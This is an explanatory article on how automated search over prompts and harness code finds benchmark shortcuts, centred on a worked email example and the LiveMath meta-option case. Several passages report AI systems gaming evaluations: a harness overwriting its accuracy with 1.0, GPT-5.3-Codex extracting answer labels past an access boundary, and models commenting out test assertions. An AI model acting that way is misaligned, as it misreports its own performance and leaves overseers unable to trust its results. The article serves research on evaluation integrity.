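# Benchmark shortcuts found by automated search over prompts and code

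## How automated search over prompts and code works

In automated harness optimisation, one AI system rewrites the text and software around another, and rewrites are kept or discarded based on a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that can be marked automatically. The executor, a large language model whose weights never change, attempts the tasks. Everything around it is the harness: the prompts, the tools it may call, files of standing advice (skill files), the memory it carries between steps, and the control code that determines when to call the model and how to handle its reply. A second model or agent, the proposer, reviews earlier attempts and suggests edits to the harness.

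An automated search over prompts and code can find real improvements. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold performance gap between harnesses around the same model on the same benchmark. The search can also find shortcuts, which raise the score by using a pattern in the benchmark that the intended task does not require. A shortcut and a real improvement may receive the same score.

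An early method, OPRO (2023), gave a language model its previous solutions with their scores and prompted it for better ones. In 2024, TextGrad added written criticism, and other projects began to search over whole agent workflows. The biggest change since then is in how much feedback the model proposing candidates can read. Lee and colleagues estimate that evaluating one candidate produced about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of feedback in OPRO and up to 10 million in their own system.

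### The search loop

In a hypothetical benchmark, the executor must send each of 40 customer emails to one of five departments. The benchmark's makers have recorded the right department for every email.

The search begins with a plain starting harness, $H_0$. The executor works through the emails inside it, and the loop stores a transcript of each attempt with its reward, here 1 for the right department and 0 for a wrong one. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, define the score of a harness as its average reward. For a harness $H$ and $n$ tasks:

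$$S(H) = \frac{r_1(H) + r_2(H) + \dots + r_n(H)}{n}$$

Here $r_i(H)$ is the reward for the executor's attempt at task $i$ inside harness $H$. If the executor gets 27 of the 40 emails right, the score is 0.675.

Next the proposer opens the stored record, looks for what the failures have in common, and writes one or more new harnesses. The executor attempts the same 40 emails inside each of them, the loop adds the new transcripts and rewards to the record, and the proposer starts again. After a set number of rounds the loop returns the best scorer:

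$$H_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{H \in C} S(H)$$

The set $C$ holds every candidate that the loop has scored on these tasks, the starting harness included, so the winner's recorded score can never fall below the starting score. (The best of many noisy scores is also partly luck.)

The proposer can be the same model as the executor or a much stronger one. Lee and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the proposer, and a typical run tried about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. In one run, the agent opened a median of 82 files per round, split about evenly between old harness code and old transcripts. On a text-classification problem, the median candidate reached 50.0% accuracy when the proposer could read the transcripts, and 34.6% when it had only the code and the scores. Access to transcripts lets a proposer diagnose failures, but it also lets it detect that one answer is repeatedly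 correct.

It is less clear how well the proposer can predict the effects of its own edits. *Towards Direct Evaluation of Harness Optimizers via Priority Ranking* (2026) examined 150 harnesses from real optimisation runs and judged between 44.8% and 48.2% of the update steps harmful, depending on the optimiser. On the two-way question of whether an update would help or hurt, three models averaged between 33% and 55% accuracy. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the proposer in their own system predicted fixes better than chance. Of the tasks it expected to fix, 33.7% did get fixed, against 6.5% for random predictions. It was less accurate about the tasks it expected to break, with 11.8% correct against 5.6% for random predictions. This evidence suggests that the search depends substantially on the scoring step to filter edits whose effects the proposer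 often cannot predict.

### What the optimiser may edit

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes prompt engineering, which changes the instructions, from context engineering, which changes the evidence given to the model, and harness engineering, which covers the whole operating environment. Optimisers differ in how much of this environment they let the proposer change.

GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) edits only the instructions, leaving the model weights and the order of the calls fixed. In each round, it takes a prompt from its pool, runs it on a small batch of tasks, and shows a language model the prompt, the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages. That model writes a revised prompt. If the revision scores higher on the same batch than the prompt it was based on, GEPA scores it on a second set of tasks and adds it to the pool.

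To choose which prompt to build on, GEPA finds the prompts that have the top score on at least one task of the second set, discards those that another prompt dominates, and picks at random among the rest, weighting each by the number of tasks it leads. The chosen prompt may not have the best average. This method keeps the search from getting stuck on one early success, but it also means that a prompt can remain a candidate because of its scores on very few tasks. The resulting prompts are long. One starting prompt was a single line asking for a search query, and its successor was a page of advice that used the population of the Madeira archipelago as an example.

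*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) edits one skill document, a page or so of advice that the executor receives with each task. By default, the executor attempts 40 tasks per step. An optimiser model studies the failures and successes separately, in groups of eight, and proposes additions, deletions and replacements. Further calls merge and rank the proposals, and SkillOpt applies only the top few, four at first and two by the end. It keeps the changed document only if the score on a separate set of tasks strictly rises. In the six runs that Yang and colleagues describe in detail, SkillOpt kept between one and four updates, and the final documents were 379 to 1,995 tokens long.

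SkillOpt's instructions forbid the optimiser model from hardcoding task-specific answers or values into the document. However, the ranking instructions give first priority to edits that address the most widespread failures, and a lower priority to generality. This is sensible protection against a rule written for one odd task, but it does little against a rule that exploits a regularity found in half the benchmark, because that rule would fix many failures at once and be ranked first.

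Agentic Harness Engineering, or AHE, lets the proposer edit seven kinds of component, each stored as a file: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs between the model's steps), skills, settings for helper agents, and long-term memory. Lin and colleagues started it from a harness with a single tool for running shell commands. With every edit, the proposer predicts which tasks the edit should fix and which it might break, and the loop keeps or reverts the edit based on the next round's results. The proposer cannot change the marking program or the model's settings, so it cannot raise the score by disabling the marking program or giving the model more reasoning time per call. These restrictions still allow a harness that passes tasks by exploiting a quirk in them.

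Ten rounds of AHE raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%. Lin and colleagues then added each new component to the starting harness on its own. Memory raised the score to 75.3%, tools to 73.0% and middleware to 71.9%, while the new system prompt lowered it to 67.4%. This was one campaign, and one task is worth 1.1 points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. Still, most of the useful changes seem to have been outside the system prompt, where a prompt optimiser could not have made them.

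Meta-Harness gives the search the most freedom, since each candidate is a Python program and the proposer may change any part of it or write a new one. Before full scoring, a candidate only has to pass a quick test that it loads and runs. Some of the results are clearly useful. On Terminal-Bench 2, the best program Lee and colleagues found lists the installed languages and files before the executor's first move, which saves it a few turns of looking around. But a program can pass the quick test without calling the model, and Ding and colleagues later found evolved harnesses that never called it.

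### The same shortcut as a sentence and as a branch

Suppose the makers of the email benchmark wrote all twelve billing emails from one template that includes an order number, and no other email in the set has one. In the benchmark, an order number then identifies a billing email, but real customers quote order numbers for many reasons, such as a late parcel. The link between order numbers and billing is a dataset artifact, a regularity that comes from how someone built the test.

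A proposer that can edit only the prompt might add this sentence:

> If the email quotes an order number, the department is Billing.

A proposer that can edit code might write this:

```python
def route(email):
    if "Order no." in email:
        return "Billing"
    return ask_model(PROMPT + email)
```

With the starting harness, the executor classified 6 of the 12 billing emails and 21 of the other 28 correctly. The code gets all 12 billing emails right, which raises the score from 27 out of 40 to 33, or 0.825. The sentence reaches the same score if the executor follows it every time. But the executor still reads each email and might classify a complaint about a broken kettle differently. The code prevents this because the model never runs on those 12 emails. A skill file could hold the same rule as a default with exceptions. Ding and colleagues found three different optimisers writing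 one real shortcut in these three forms.

### The three splits and what each gives away

Researchers usually divide the tasks into three parts: a search split, a validation split and a held-out test set. The proposer can study the transcripts and results of every attempt on the search split. The validation split is used to choose among candidates. The test set is used only after the search has ended, so the optimiser gets no information from it during the run. However, information starts to leak if researchers look at the test score, adjust the optimiser and run it again.

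Search methods differ in how much they reveal about the validation split. When Ding and colleagues added a validation split to Meta-Harness, the proposer saw only each candidate's total validation score. Their split for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, had 24 tasks, so the total could take only 25 values. That is less than five bits of information per candidate, but the proposer received a new score with every candidate. SkillOpt makes fuller use of validation scores by giving rejected edits back to the optimiser model, along with the drop in score that each caused. Over many steps, the model can learn what kind of rule raises the validation score without having read any of the validation tasks.

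The original experiments did not all keep three separate parts.

| Optimiser | What the proposer studies | What decides which candidate wins | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Small batches with transcripts and written feedback | Average score on validation tasks whose text it cannot read | Separate tasks |
| SkillOpt | Batches of attempts from the training tasks | Total score on a separate selection split | Separate tasks |
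| AHE | All 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 | Score on the same 89 tasks | The same 89 tasks, then 500 from SWE-bench Verified |
| Meta-Harness | The search split, with all past code and transcripts | Score on the search split | Separate tasks for classification and mathematics; the same 89 for Terminal-Bench 2 |

Lee and colleagues defend searching and testing on the same Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. They argue that they are using the benchmark to discover a good harness, that other teams openly tune on it, and that its 89 expensive tasks are too few to split. They also searched the evolved code for text specific to particular tasks. The only tasks outside AHE's search were from SWE-bench Verified, where the evolved harness scored 75.6% and the starting one 75.2%, a difference of two tasks in 500. Lin and colleagues also report gains of 2.3 to 10.1 points when they moved the harness to other models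 and reasoning settings, but those trials reused the original 89 tasks.

### When a method and a shortcut tie

In the email example, a rival harness could have a prompt that explains what counts as a billing matter. The executor uses this explanation to get the same twelve billing emails right, with no change on the rest. The rival harness also scores 33 out of 40, and its reward on every task matches that of the order-number rule. The selection formula includes only the average reward, so it cannot distinguish the two.

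Researchers want a high expected reward over all tasks of a kind, including emails that nobody has written yet, but the loop computes an average over only the tasks at hand. Lee and colleagues write their objective as the expected reward. The two harnesses would score differently on a mailbox full of late parcels. Their scores cannot differ on these 40 emails, and a validation split made from the same template would not reveal the difference either.

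When two candidates would produce the same score, the search may keep whichever it tries first. SkillOpt rejects any edit that leaves the validation score unchanged, and AHE replaces its best harness only when a later one scores higher. If the order-number rule is accepted first, the careful explanation doesn't raise the score and is rejected.

Any preference for general methods therefore has to come from outside the scoring, most likely from the proposer. Lee and colleagues argue that searching over programs favours reusable methods because coding models tend to write coherent algorithms rather than brittle, hard-coded answers. In partial support, their classification harness averaged 73.1% on nine datasets not used in the search, against 70.2% for the best hand-designed rival. But the proposer's tendencies affect only which candidates enter the pool. The search then selects among them by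 score, so it will choose a shortcut that scores a point higher than a legitimate method.

A second objective can make the search more likely to select a shortcut. Meta-Harness can score candidates on both accuracy and the amount of text the model has to read, and it ranks a candidate higher if it is better on one measure and no worse on the other. The branch that returns "Billing" sends the model no text for twelve of the 40 emails, so a program with that branch ranks above an equally accurate one that sends the model every email.

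## What counts as a shortcut, and what does not

The order-number rule is easy to recognise as a shortcut because the email example includes a description of how the benchmark's makers wrote the emails. An evolved harness has no such description and may run to hundreds of lines, so a reviewer has to decide whether each rule would help anyone outside the benchmark.

Ding and colleagues give a test for shortcuts, which they call overfitting. A mechanism in the harness counts as a shortcut if it raises the score through a pattern specific to the benchmark or the search split, without making the agent better at the task's objective in general. Its benefit may disappear on new tasks that have the same objective but lack the pattern.

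In symbols, let $H$ be the evolved harness and $H_{-m}$ the same harness with mechanism $m$ switched off. On a set of tasks $X$, the benefit of the mechanism is

$$B_X(m) = S_X(H) - S_X(H_{-m})$$

A shortcut has a positive benefit on the benchmark, but its benefit may be zero or negative on tasks with the same objective that lack the pattern. The order-number rule has a benefit of 0.15 on the benchmark. Without order numbers in the emails, the rule never fires and its benefit is zero. In a mailbox full of emails about late parcels, its benefit is negative because the rule overrides answers that the executor would have got right.

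The test applies to each mechanism separately because one harness can contain both shortcuts and mechanisms that help generally. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, one evolved harness sent the executor a notice whenever an edit command changed no file, which is useful in any code repository. The same harness also issued a warning if the executor's patch added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more, because successful fixes in this benchmark are nearly always short. Ding and colleagues classed the warning as overfitting, since it may push the executor to shorten a valid long patch outside the benchmark. They had kept only bugs that could take at most an hour to resolve, which probably made short fixes even more common.

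A shortcut counts as one whether or not it was intended. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI Agents That Matter* that developers can take shortcuts unintentionally, and a proposer that edits towards a higher score can also produce them without any intent to cheat.

Almost any useful rule fails on some tasks, so a rule is not a shortcut just because it may fail on a new one. A prompt in English might lose its benefit on emails in Finnish, and nobody would call it a shortcut for that reason. Failure on new tasks can identify a shortcut only once someone has said which new tasks matter.

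### How shortcuts work and how far they reach

Ding and colleagues divide shortcuts by how they work. Direct shortcuts bypass the executor or fix its answer in advance. They include constant answers, lookup tables, string-matching rules, conditions that apply to only one item, and code that never calls the model. Benchmark-derived heuristics still use the executor but give it patterns from how the benchmark was built, such as a threshold fitted to the benchmark's statistics, a rule reverse-engineered from how its makers generated the tasks, or a fixed recipe for solving them. The patch-size warning is one such heuristic.

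*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) divides shortcuts by whether they work on a particular task or across the benchmark. A task-specific shortcut recognises a particular task, for example by detecting one question's identifier and opening the document known to hold the answer, and it fails on other tasks. A benchmark-wide shortcut relies on the protocol, which is how the benchmark presents all its tasks: file names, folder layout, the order of search results and the format of tool outputs. For example, if the supporting evidence usually sits in one group of files, a harness can search that group first, and this will work on tasks the proposer has never seen.

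The two divisions cut across each other, as some possible edits to the email harness show.

| | Task-specific | Benchmark-wide |
|---|---|---|
| Direct shortcut | A table that pairs each of the 40 emails with its department | A branch that returns "Billing" for any email with an order number |
| Benchmark-derived heuristic | Advice that emails over 180 words are complaints, which happens to fit three emails in the search split | Advice to guess Billing when unsure, because 30% of the benchmark's emails are billing matters |

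Zhu and colleagues also define a quantity for each kind of reach. Write $G$ for the gain of the evolved harness over the starting one. The first quantity compares the gain on the search split with the gain on held-out tasks:

$$\Delta_{\text{TS}} = G_{\text{search}} - G_{\text{held-out}}$$

The second compares the gain on the benchmark as released with the gain on a version that has the same tasks and answers but no pattern to exploit:

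$$\Delta_{\text{BS}} = G_{\text{released}} - G_{\text{neutral}}$$

The table of 40 answers raises the search score from 27 to 40, a gain of 0.325, but doesn't help on new emails, so $\Delta_{\text{TS}}$ is 0.325. The order-number rule gains 0.15 on the search split. If the held-out emails come from the same template in the same proportions, it gains 0.15 there too, so its $\Delta_{\text{TS}}$ is zero. Only the neutral version, which has no order numbers, reveals this shortcut, with a $\Delta_{\text{BS}}$ of 0.15. Building that version requires knowing what to remove.

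### Spending more computation

A harness can also raise its score by using more compute on each task. If it runs the executor on every email five times and takes the majority answer, the score will often rise. It should rise on next month's emails too, because voting does not depend on how the benchmark was built. This is test-time scaling, and Ding and colleagues account for it separately from shortcuts. On CREATE, a benchmark that rewards large pools of varied answers, one of their evolved harnesses made 20 model calls per item, and they detected no overfitting in it. Whether such a gain is worthwhile depends on the extra cost and delay.

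Gains from repeated attempts are still easy to mistake for better design. Kapoor and colleagues re-ran three published coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with a simple loop. Whenever the model's code failed the example tests, the loop called the model again with slightly more randomness. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the best agent's, and one of the three agents cost over 50 times as much to run as the loop.

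Retrying is a less clear case than voting. A retry loop uses the example tests that come with each problem to decide when to stop, so it doesn't help users who supply no tests, even though they also want working code. Read strictly, the definition makes a retry loop scored on HumanEval a shortcut for those users, but a legitimate use of extra compute for users who do supply tests.

### Tampering with the marking or the records

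With a shortcut, the marking program works as intended. It compares the executor's answers with the correct ones, and they match. Tampering interferes with that process. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives the example of a mostly harmless harness change that includes two lines replacing the computed accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

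They describe each case by the operation it affects (running a candidate, evaluating it, selecting it, recording it, or passing material to later rounds) and by the obligation it breaks. Two of their seven obligations are that a record must match the value it represents and that an action must stay within its permitted access. They first describe tampering as higher measured performance with no matching gain in capability, which would also cover the order-number rule. The taxonomy is stricter because it requires a broken obligation that an auditor can identify by comparing the old code with the new. A rule that gives a correct answer for a bad reason does not necessarily break one.

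A simple way to tell a shortcut from an overwritten score is to rerun the harness on the same tasks, with a grading program and records that it cannot alter. The score will stay the same if the harness used a shortcut, but not if it overwrote its accuracy.

Using stolen answers can involve both tampering and a direct shortcut. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents build other agents and submit them for scoring. The correct answers are kept in a separate container, and an auditing agent later checks for hardcoded answers. Even so, GPT-5.3-Codex extracted answer labels during an ordinary development run. Extracting the labels is tampering because it crosses an access boundary. But a harness with a table of stolen labels would keep its score even under a marking program that had not been tampered with, so the table itself is a direct shortcut.

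The executor can also cheat without help from the harness. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test transcripts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and found models commenting out assertion checks so that unit tests would pass. This happened in at least 0.2% of the SWE-bench Verified logs. Unlike a rule in the harness, which applies to every attempt, this kind of cheating affects only one attempt at one task.

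### Answers the model already knows

Training-data contamination means that a model saw the test tasks or their answers during training. Anything the executor memorised is stored in its weights, which stay fixed during the search, so it is available in both the starting and evolved harnesses and mostly raises both scores. It contributes to the gain only if an edit helps the executor recall a memorised answer.

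Kapoor and colleagues consider shortcuts in agents a much more serious problem than contamination. A model trained on a test task may or may not have memorized it, but a developer can program the answer directly into an agent. In principle, a lookup table could score 100% on many agent benchmarks.

What counts as a shortcut is less clear when the proposer writes facts it remembers about a benchmark into the harness. Ding and colleagues suspect this happened on ALFWorld, a well-known simulation of household tasks, where the evolved rules covered situations not in the search split. Their suspicion is plausible, because in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026), where agents designed models for monitoring machines, the agents recognised most of the datasets from the documentation alone. Once such facts are in the code, they meet the definition of a shortcut, even though they came from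 training data rather than transcripts.

An executor may also look up an answer during the test. Hamin and Edelman call this solution contamination and found models fetching newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. If the proposer writes that step into the harness, it becomes a benchmark-wide shortcut. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar case. Some SWE-bench Verified images left future commits accessible, so a harness could have the executor look for the fix in the repository's history.

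### Adapting to the work

Optimisers are supposed to fit a harness to its documents, tools and users, so a useful definition of a shortcut can't cover every specialised rule. Zhu and colleagues call a gain adaptation if it relies on information that solving the task requires, such as the content of the documents or the meaning of a tool's output. They call it a shortcut if it relies on a feature of the protocol that the task does not require and that just happens to correlate with the right answer in this release of the benchmark.

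In a multiple-choice test, writing the reply as "Answer: X" so that the marking program can read it is adaptation, while preferring option C because it is often correct is a shortcut. Shuffling the options leaves every question intact and removes only the gain from preferring C. In SWE-bench Verified, learning which test framework a repository uses is adaptation, while reading the fix in the repository's later commits is a shortcut. Deleting those commits removes the shortcut.

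A harness may be able to rely on some features of a tool but not others. For example, a search tool might return its results as JSON, a text format with named fields. If the system's operators guarantee the field names, a harness may rely on them. The order of the fields is usually an accident, and a harness that takes whichever comes first will break when the order changes. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat a gain that vanishes under a changed protocol as evidence that the harness is sensitive to the change, but calling this a shortcut also requires knowing what the deployment guarantees. Some sensitive edits are sound ideas implemented in a brittle way, and the proposer can repair them.

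### Three hard cases

A proposer working on questions about US Treasury documents might write the instruction "keep an explicit unit for every operand". The proposer found this specialised rule by studying failures on the benchmark, but confusing thousands with millions gives a wrong answer in any set of accounts, so the rule uses information that the task requires. Zhu and colleagues count it as adaptation. They would not count a rule that finds the unit by looking at the line above the table, where this text conversion usually puts it. The wording of an instruction does not show how the executor will find the unit, and a harness containing the first instruction lost its gain when they changed the format of the search results.

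Suppose the proposer adds a calculator for an arithmetic benchmark and the score jumps. Ding and colleagues define the agent as the model and harness together, and their test is whether the agent has become better at its objective. If the objective is correct sums, the agent has improved, and the benefit will carry over to any new sum that the executor enters properly. But the new score does not measure how well the model does arithmetic unaided.

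How the proposer installs the calculator also matters. If the calculator is a tool that the executor can call, it works however a user phrases the question. If it is a branch that matches "What is 17 + 25?" and computes the result without calling the model, it may fail on "Add 17 to 25". The branch is a shortcut if real users write in both ways. If the harness will only ever receive sums in the first form, from another program, the branch takes less compute and is more reliable than a model, and skipping the model call is not a fault. Skipped calls are on the list of direct shortcuts because they often accompany a reliance on benchmark patterns. They are good grounds for suspicion, but each case still has to be judged by the definition.

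In the last case, a firm builds a harness to answer questions about its own reports. The proposer infers that the firm's amounts are in thousands of dollars unless a table gives another unit, and adds this rule to the prompt. If only this firm will use the system, the rule is adaptation and may be the most useful line in the harness. If the firm publishes the score as evidence that its system can read financial reports, the rule is a shortcut, because it will cause thousandfold errors on reports from companies that use whole dollars.

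*Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* defends this kind of specialisation. It distinguishes building a separate model for each machine from overfitting, which means tuning a model to the same data used to evaluate it. The firm can check for overfitting by testing the rule on reports that the optimiser did not use, preferably later ones. A style that has held for ten years may change with a new finance director, and a test on old reports would miss that.

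In both the calculator case and the company case, the code stays the same, but the verdict changes because someone wants to use the score to draw a conclusion about a different population of tasks. Whether a mechanism is a shortcut therefore depends on the population, and the label is incomplete until someone names it.

### Levels of generality

Kapoor and colleagues made much the same point in 2024, before automated harness search was common. They argued that an agent that does well on a Python benchmark but cannot program in any other language may or may not be a problem, depending entirely on the agent's purpose and on how much generality the benchmark's makers want. They distinguished four levels of generality and argued that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out material should differ from what its developers could study.

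| Level | What the benchmark covers | What to hold out | Benchmarks with suitable held-out material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task under stable conditions, such as US grade-school mathematics problems | New samples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on a site that gets redesigned | Samples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
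| Domain-general | Any task in one domain, such as using the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | Tasks in several domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

(A "task" here is a kind of work such as booking flights. In Zhu and colleagues' phrase "task-specific shortcut", it is a single benchmark item.)

Only 5 of the 17 benchmarks passed, even counting those whose developers had only said they intended to add suitable held-out material. A later taxonomy in *Ready For General Agents?* has five levels and places nothing at the top level, a unified evaluation of general agents.

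The main case was STeP, the agent that then led the ranking on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. STeP solved 35.8% of the tasks, over ten percentage points more than the next agent. Its developers had written fixed policies for the kinds of task in the benchmark. For example, to visit a user's profile on the Reddit copy, STeP adds "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address.

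Kapoor and colleagues did not accuse the developers of bad practice. STeP's stated aim was to combine policies for fixed tasks known in advance, and the design makes sense for that aim. The score is misleading for a company choosing a web agent from the ranking, because a site can change its addresses and a long task may call on dozens of such policies. From reading the policies, Kapoor and colleagues also expected STeP's accuracy to fall drastically on unseen websites. They did not test this, but an address rule for one site seems unlikely to help on another.

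They argued that a benchmark's makers should be responsible for preventing shortcuts, because designing a benchmark without them is much easier than inspecting every agent. Automated search strengthens this argument by producing more harnesses to inspect, but it also makes such a benchmark harder to design, because a proposer may find patterns that the makers never noticed.

### Who decides what the task is

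The obvious objection is that the definition depends on opinion. Words such as "intended" and "objective" do not appear in the code, and reasonable people will interpret them differently. A maintainer tired of sprawling patches could call the patch-size warning good engineering advice. Benchmark makers often don't say what level of generality they have in mind, and Kapoor and colleagues had to guess it in many of the 17 cases. A developer could also abuse the definition by waiting for the results and then choosing whichever population makes the harness appear free of shortcuts.

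Looking only at the form of an edit would avoid the judgement, but it can miss shortcuts. *HarnessCompass* (2026) takes roughly this approach and tries to restrict the proposer to task-agnostic changes. This restriction has the same weakness as SkillOpt's ban on hardcoding. The order-number rule names no particular email, so a reviewer needs to know the task to see what is wrong with it, and could otherwise easily pass it as general advice about billing.

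A better reply is that anyone who uses a benchmark score has already made this judgement. Someone who uses a score of 0.825 on 40 emails to predict performance on next month's mailbox is claiming that the 40 emails represent it. The definition requires them to state that claim. Hamin and Edelman also rely on such a judgement when they define cheating by the gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how its makers implemented it.

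People can also make the judgement before the search and write it down so that others can check it. Zhu and colleagues first specify which parts of the protocol may vary. A changed benchmark must pass seven automatic checks, which confirm among other things that the questions, answers and document contents are the same, that the same tools are available, and that the marking program gives the same verdicts on fixed examples. They then measure whether the gain survives. For transcripts, NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a written rubric for each benchmark, which explains the intended solution and gives examples of what to include and exclude under every category. Several reviewer models score each transcript, and the system combines their scores.

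Limited evidence suggests that reviewers can agree once the rules are explicit. Lu and colleagues compared their auditing agent with a human annotator on eight runs, and the two gave the same verdict every time. But the setup was designed to provoke cheating, the agents had no valid key for calling the model they needed, and seven of the eight runs contained clear violations. The result is therefore only weak evidence that reviewers would agree on a less clear case, such as a patch-size warning.

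Ding and colleagues leave such cases to a human reviewer, who checks the evidence for each suspected shortcut against the task and its intended use. Two reviewers who disagree about the warning can run the harness with and without it on the repositories they care about. If they can't agree on which repositories to use, they disagree about what the score is for, and reading the code more closely won't resolve that.

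## Matching a recurring answer: the LiveMath multiple-choice benchmark

Dataset artifacts raised benchmark scores long before anyone automated the search for them. A well-known example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers photo captions and had them write three sentences for each: one that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

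In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences alone. Without the captions, it should have done no better than always giving the most common label, which is right only about a third of the time. Instead, it chose the right label for about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. It could do this because the workers had fallen into habits. Many wrote false sentences by adding a negation such as "nobody", and true ones by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Three leading models scored around 85% on the full SNLI test set, but only around 70% on the pairs that the classifier got wrong.

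Those models learned the artifact during training. A harness optimiser can instead write the same kind of pattern into a prompt or program. On LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions about research mathematics, the pattern is a single sentence.

### An option that is always correct

LiveMath is almost certainly LiveMathematicianBench, although Ding and colleagues cite a 2025 collection of olympiad problems for it. They describe multiple-choice questions on research mathematics and follow the data split from SkillOpt. Yang and colleagues use "LiveMath" as their abbreviation for LiveMathematicianBench. The 35 search, 18 validation and 124 test questions also add up to 177, the size of LiveMathematicianBench.

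*LiveMathematicianBench* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) bases each question on the main theorem of a recent mathematics preprint. A language model turns the theorem into a question, often about the strongest statement that holds under certain assumptions, with the theorem's conclusion as the correct option. It then writes four wrong options, using a summary of the proof to make them tempting. Some change a constant or claim more than the theorem proves. According to the project page, one of the five options is true but weaker than the correct one.

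He and colleagues worried that strong models would test each option against the question instead of reasoning towards an answer, so in some questions they replaced the correct option with the sentence "One of the remaining options is correct, but a stronger result can be proven." In one example, the theorem gives an exact formula for an exponent. Three of the remaining options alter the exponent. The fourth, that some positive exponent exists, is true but weaker than the theorem, so the new sentence (the meta-option) is the right answer.

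The change made the questions much harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67.4% of the ordinary questions correctly but only 17.6% of those with the meta-option, less than the 20% expected from guessing among five options. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 30.6%. These percentages fit a benchmark with 85 meta-option questions and 92 ordinary ones.

However, the published procedure inserts the meta-option only by replacing a correct answer. It has no step that adds it as a wrong option elsewhere, so the meta-option is correct wherever it appears. Each question is sound on its own, and the pattern is visible only across several questions, but the quality checks looked at questions one at a time. A scoring rubric covered wording that gives away the answer, and human reviewers checked all 177 questions for problems such as a second correct answer.

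He and colleagues ran a test much like the one-sentence classifier. They gave a model each question without its options and discarded the questions it could answer. But this artifact is in the options, so a classifier trained on the options without the questions would probably have revealed it at once.

A later filtering step may have made the artifact more common. For each theorem, He and colleagues kept only the hardest version of the question, and they dropped the theorem if a strong model had solved every version. Models do badly on the meta-option, so questions containing it were more likely to be kept.

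### Three ways to write the same rule

The meta-option appears in 21 of the 35 search questions and 53 of the 124 test questions, and Ding and colleagues found it correct every time. A proposer has a good chance of noticing this because executors tend to avoid the option, so many of their failures share the same correct answer.

Meta-Harness, SkillOpt and AHE all produced a rule about the option. The Meta-Harness program for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small executor with 0.8 billion parameters, works roughly like this:

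```python
def solve(question):
    for label, text in question.options.items():
        if "stronger result can be proven" in text:
            return label
    votes = [ask_model(p, question) for p in PROMPTS]
    return most_common(votes)
```

If the option is present, the program returns its letter without calling the model. Otherwise it calls the model several times with different prompts and takes a majority vote.

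SkillOpt put the rule into its skill document for Qwen3.5-4B. The document makes the meta-option the "working default", which the executor may reject only if another option exactly matches the strongest known result. AHE, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the executor, added a passage to the system prompt. Ding and colleagues describe this passage as an instruction to pick the meta-option without solving the problem, but the lines they print are a milder instruction to treat it as a serious candidate and choose it if a stronger true statement exists.

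That last condition is what the option means. Executors may have been treating the option as filler, and correcting that mistake is adaptation by the definition used earlier. The three rules would give different results on a version of LiveMath that also used the meta-option as a wrong answer, next to the full theorem. AHE's printed advice would still be right, SkillOpt's default would often mislead the executor, and the Meta-Harness branch would get all the new questions wrong. Yet removing AHE's passage wiped out its whole gain on the search split. On the released benchmark, even mild advice to consider the option seriously pushes the model towards an answer that is never wrong.

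Ding and colleagues present the three discoveries as independent. The optimisers differ, but all used Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer, so a tendency of that model could have contributed to the agreement.

### What the rule is worth

Ding and colleagues report that, with the 0.8B executor, the evolved harness correctly answered all 53 meta-option test questions and 22 of the other 71, for a total of 75 out of 124, or 60.5%.

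The rule needs no mathematics, so a fair comparison is a program that applies it and otherwise guesses. If $p$ is the share of questions with the meta-option and $a$ is the accuracy on the rest, the overall accuracy is

$$p + (1 - p)\,a$$

Here $p$ is 53/124, and guessing among five options makes $a$ equal to 1/5. The expected score is 54.2%, or about 67 questions.

| | With the meta-option | Without it | All questions |
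|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B in the evolved harness (124 test questions) | 100% | 31.0% | 60.5% |
| The rule plus random guessing (same questions) | 100% | 20.0% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no evolved harness (all 177 questions) | 17.6% | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4, no evolved harness (all 177 questions) | 30.6% | 52.2% | 41.8% |

The small model scores far higher overall than Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, the two best models that He and colleagues tested. But on the questions without the meta-option, its accuracy is less than half of Gemini's. It answers 22 of these questions correctly. Guessing would get about 14 right on average, and would get 22 or more about 2% of the time. The executor and the voting therefore seem to help, but they add only about eight correct answers.

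The rule cannot explain the entire search result either. On the search split, the evolved harness answered 27 more questions correctly than the starting one, but only 21 questions in that split contain the meta-option. Across their seven LiveMath settings, Ding and colleagues attribute between 57% and 100% of the search gain to shortcuts of all kinds.

### The same rule in another study

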